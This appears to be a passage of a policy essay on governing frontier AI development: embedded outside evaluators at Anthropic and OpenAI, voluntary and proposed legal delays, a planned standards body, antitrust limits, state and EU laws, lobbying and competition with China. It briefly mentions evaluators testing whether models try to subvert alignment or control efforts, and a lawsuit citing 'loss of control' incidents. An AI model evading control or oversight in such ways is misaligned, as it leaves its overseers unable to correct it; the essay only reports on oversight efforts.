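Anthropic carried out most of its promise within about five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

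Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Its first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the developer. An evaluator that could lose a large contract has a financial conflict of interest much like that of a director who owns shares.

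OpenAI took longer and promised less. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the arrangement a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

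Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the present terms, since a project of six weeks or four months with an agreed scope does not give evaluators the continuing access an employee has. OpenAI might still extend the pilot, because it describes these agreements as a first phase. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which makes it harder for OpenAI to overstate the oversight it has accepted.

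Neither company gave its evaluators the power to stop a model. The evaluators can tell the public, and in some cases a board, what managers might prefer to keep quiet. METR now works inside both companies, so each has some independent evidence about the other without exchanging secrets. That could eventually make a promise to match a careful rival worth more.

### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

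On 30 November, besides the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, Amodei announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on later models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

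These steps count against the claim that a developer can restrain itself only if its rivals must do the same. No law required them, and competitors had not agreed to match them. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its latest Gemini model. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" among companies that are "rarely more than a few months apart", so he evidently thought Anthropic was close to the limit of how much time it could give up.

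The Anthropic CEO's proposal for a federal law suggests that he would accept a longer delay if every developer had to. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the proposal includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, about four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted alone. The comparison is rough, because a legislative proposal places no burden on its author until it passes, but it fits the idea that rivals limit how long a cautious company will wait.

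The proposed law would also require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, accept embedded evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. It would require independent tests and let the government block unsafe models. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that goes much further and would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

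### A standards body that developers pay for

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of common rule in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would fund the body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition for release in the United States.

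OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported the body's name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

FINRA has power over brokers because American law requires most of those who deal with the public to join it, so expulsion can end a broker's business. The comparison with FINRA overlooks this. A developer could leave a voluntary authority and keep selling its models. Until Congress makes membership compulsory, the authority can bind only companies that agree to join, and those are the competitors that least worry a board or trust charged with protecting a developer's mission.

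Developers also disagree about who should be in charge. Amodei argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, modeled on the one that regulates aviation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. His worry has some basis, since Washington shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model in June, which according to TechCentral showed that it could switch off the most powerful models overnight. A president would find it harder to misuse an industry body, though its members could capture it more easily.

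Even a compulsory test before release would do little to slow research. If every new model has to wait 30 days, its developer can use it during that time to build the next one. Amodei's waiting period targets this internal use, so it would affect a race towards self-improving AI much more directly.

### Whether common rules protect the leaders

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia object that rules of this kind protect incumbents. The usual argument is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A cost of $50 million a year would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it could consume a young competitor's entire income. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which answers most of this objection. The exemption would not help a small company whose model had reached the frontier,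 and such a model could be as dangerous as Google's.

A limit on speed raises a harder problem, because it tends to keep developers in the order they held when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Karpf concludes from this that the industry should not police itself, and he wants outside regulation. Zuckerberg and Huang also have interests, since Meta has been trying to catch up and Nvidia sells the chips developers need to move faster.

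### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals who agree to delay their products look a lot like a cartel restricting supply, and anyone the agreement harms can sue for three times the damage.

A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement that breaks antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer that defended an agreement with its rivals by arguing that racing was too dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

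The law allows some cooperation. A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November, or publish safety research for others to use. Courts usually judge shared technical standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. A joint limit on how fast companies improve their models would relieve the most pressure, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

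That support would have to come from legislation, because officials cannot exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act merely by encouraging it. Congress could grant an exemption, or it could impose the limit itself, which would make an agreement unnecessary. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's reason for pursuing voluntary standards at the same time: "passing laws can take time".

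### A voluntary accord and three binding laws

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has had at least some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under it. But companies could ignore the accord without breaking the law.

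California, New York and the European Union have binding laws. The table compares them with the accord and with Amodei's proposal.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Who enforces it | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nobody | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
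| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar large developers | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models, report incidents | European Commission, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Not directly, but the Commission can order a model off the EU market |
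| Amodei's proposal of November 2026 | Frontier developers under US law | Risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds | Federal government, with power to block models | Yes |

California's law requires a company to keep its published promises but lets it decide what to promise. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate, reportedly weaker framework for this law, which shows how little the law may require of a company that already does more.

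The fines are small compared with the gains from moving faster. In the example with two developers, a state that could fine only $1 million per violation would need to prove more than 8,000 violations to make cheating unprofitable. A fine of 3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion, also less than the $8 billion gain from cheating, though losing the whole European market would probably cost more. The EU's law is therefore the strongest deterrent of the three. But it governs how carefully a company manages risk, so a developer that complies can move as fast as it likes.

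Enforcement isn't limited to these statutes. In November, California sued OpenAI, a year after conditionally allowing the company to restructure. According to ITPro, the attorney general claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court had ruled on these claims. A large judgment would also warn other developers, but only after the harm had occurred, and companies in different circumstances might still think they were safe from liability.

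### Money on the other side

Chief executives have publicly supported regulation, but parts of the industry oppose strict rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave personally. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

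The fund says it wants one national framework instead of fifty state laws, which is a defensible position for companies that sell everywhere. The effect depends on what the framework contains. If Congress replaced the state laws with only disclosure requirements, developers would face the same competitive pressure as before, and fewer officials could sue them.

Mission locks have little influence over lobbying. OpenAI's directors may weigh shareholders' interests when they decide on it, and no trust or foundation controls how executives spend their own money. A trust or foundation that took seriously the argument that slowing down would help a worse rival ought to care about lobbying more than almost anything else, because a common rule would remove its company's best excuse for rushing. It could ask managers to publish what they spend on lobbying and which bills they try to weaken.

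### Developers beyond the law's reach

Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, whatever country it comes from, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. A country can forbid companies to sell an untested model within its borders, but it cannot stop another country from training one, and it can hardly recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to AI and not from technological barriers, so he is unlikely to submit Zhipu's models voluntarily.

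This brings back the worse-rival argument, now between countries. The leading country can slow down by giving up some of its lead, much as the leading team can in the race model. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and a law cuts their pace by a quarter. If Chinese developers kept up the old American pace, the lead would shrink by three months each year and last about two years and eight months. It would last longer if Chinese progress partly depends on copying American models, and less time if Chinese developers were only four months behind.

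Amodei therefore combines his slowdown with limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and with better protection against model theft. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes and leaves room for more caution. In either case, a law that covered only American developers could give Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's committee more time than they could get on their own. Once the lead ran out, they would face the same argument for haste, with China as the competitor.
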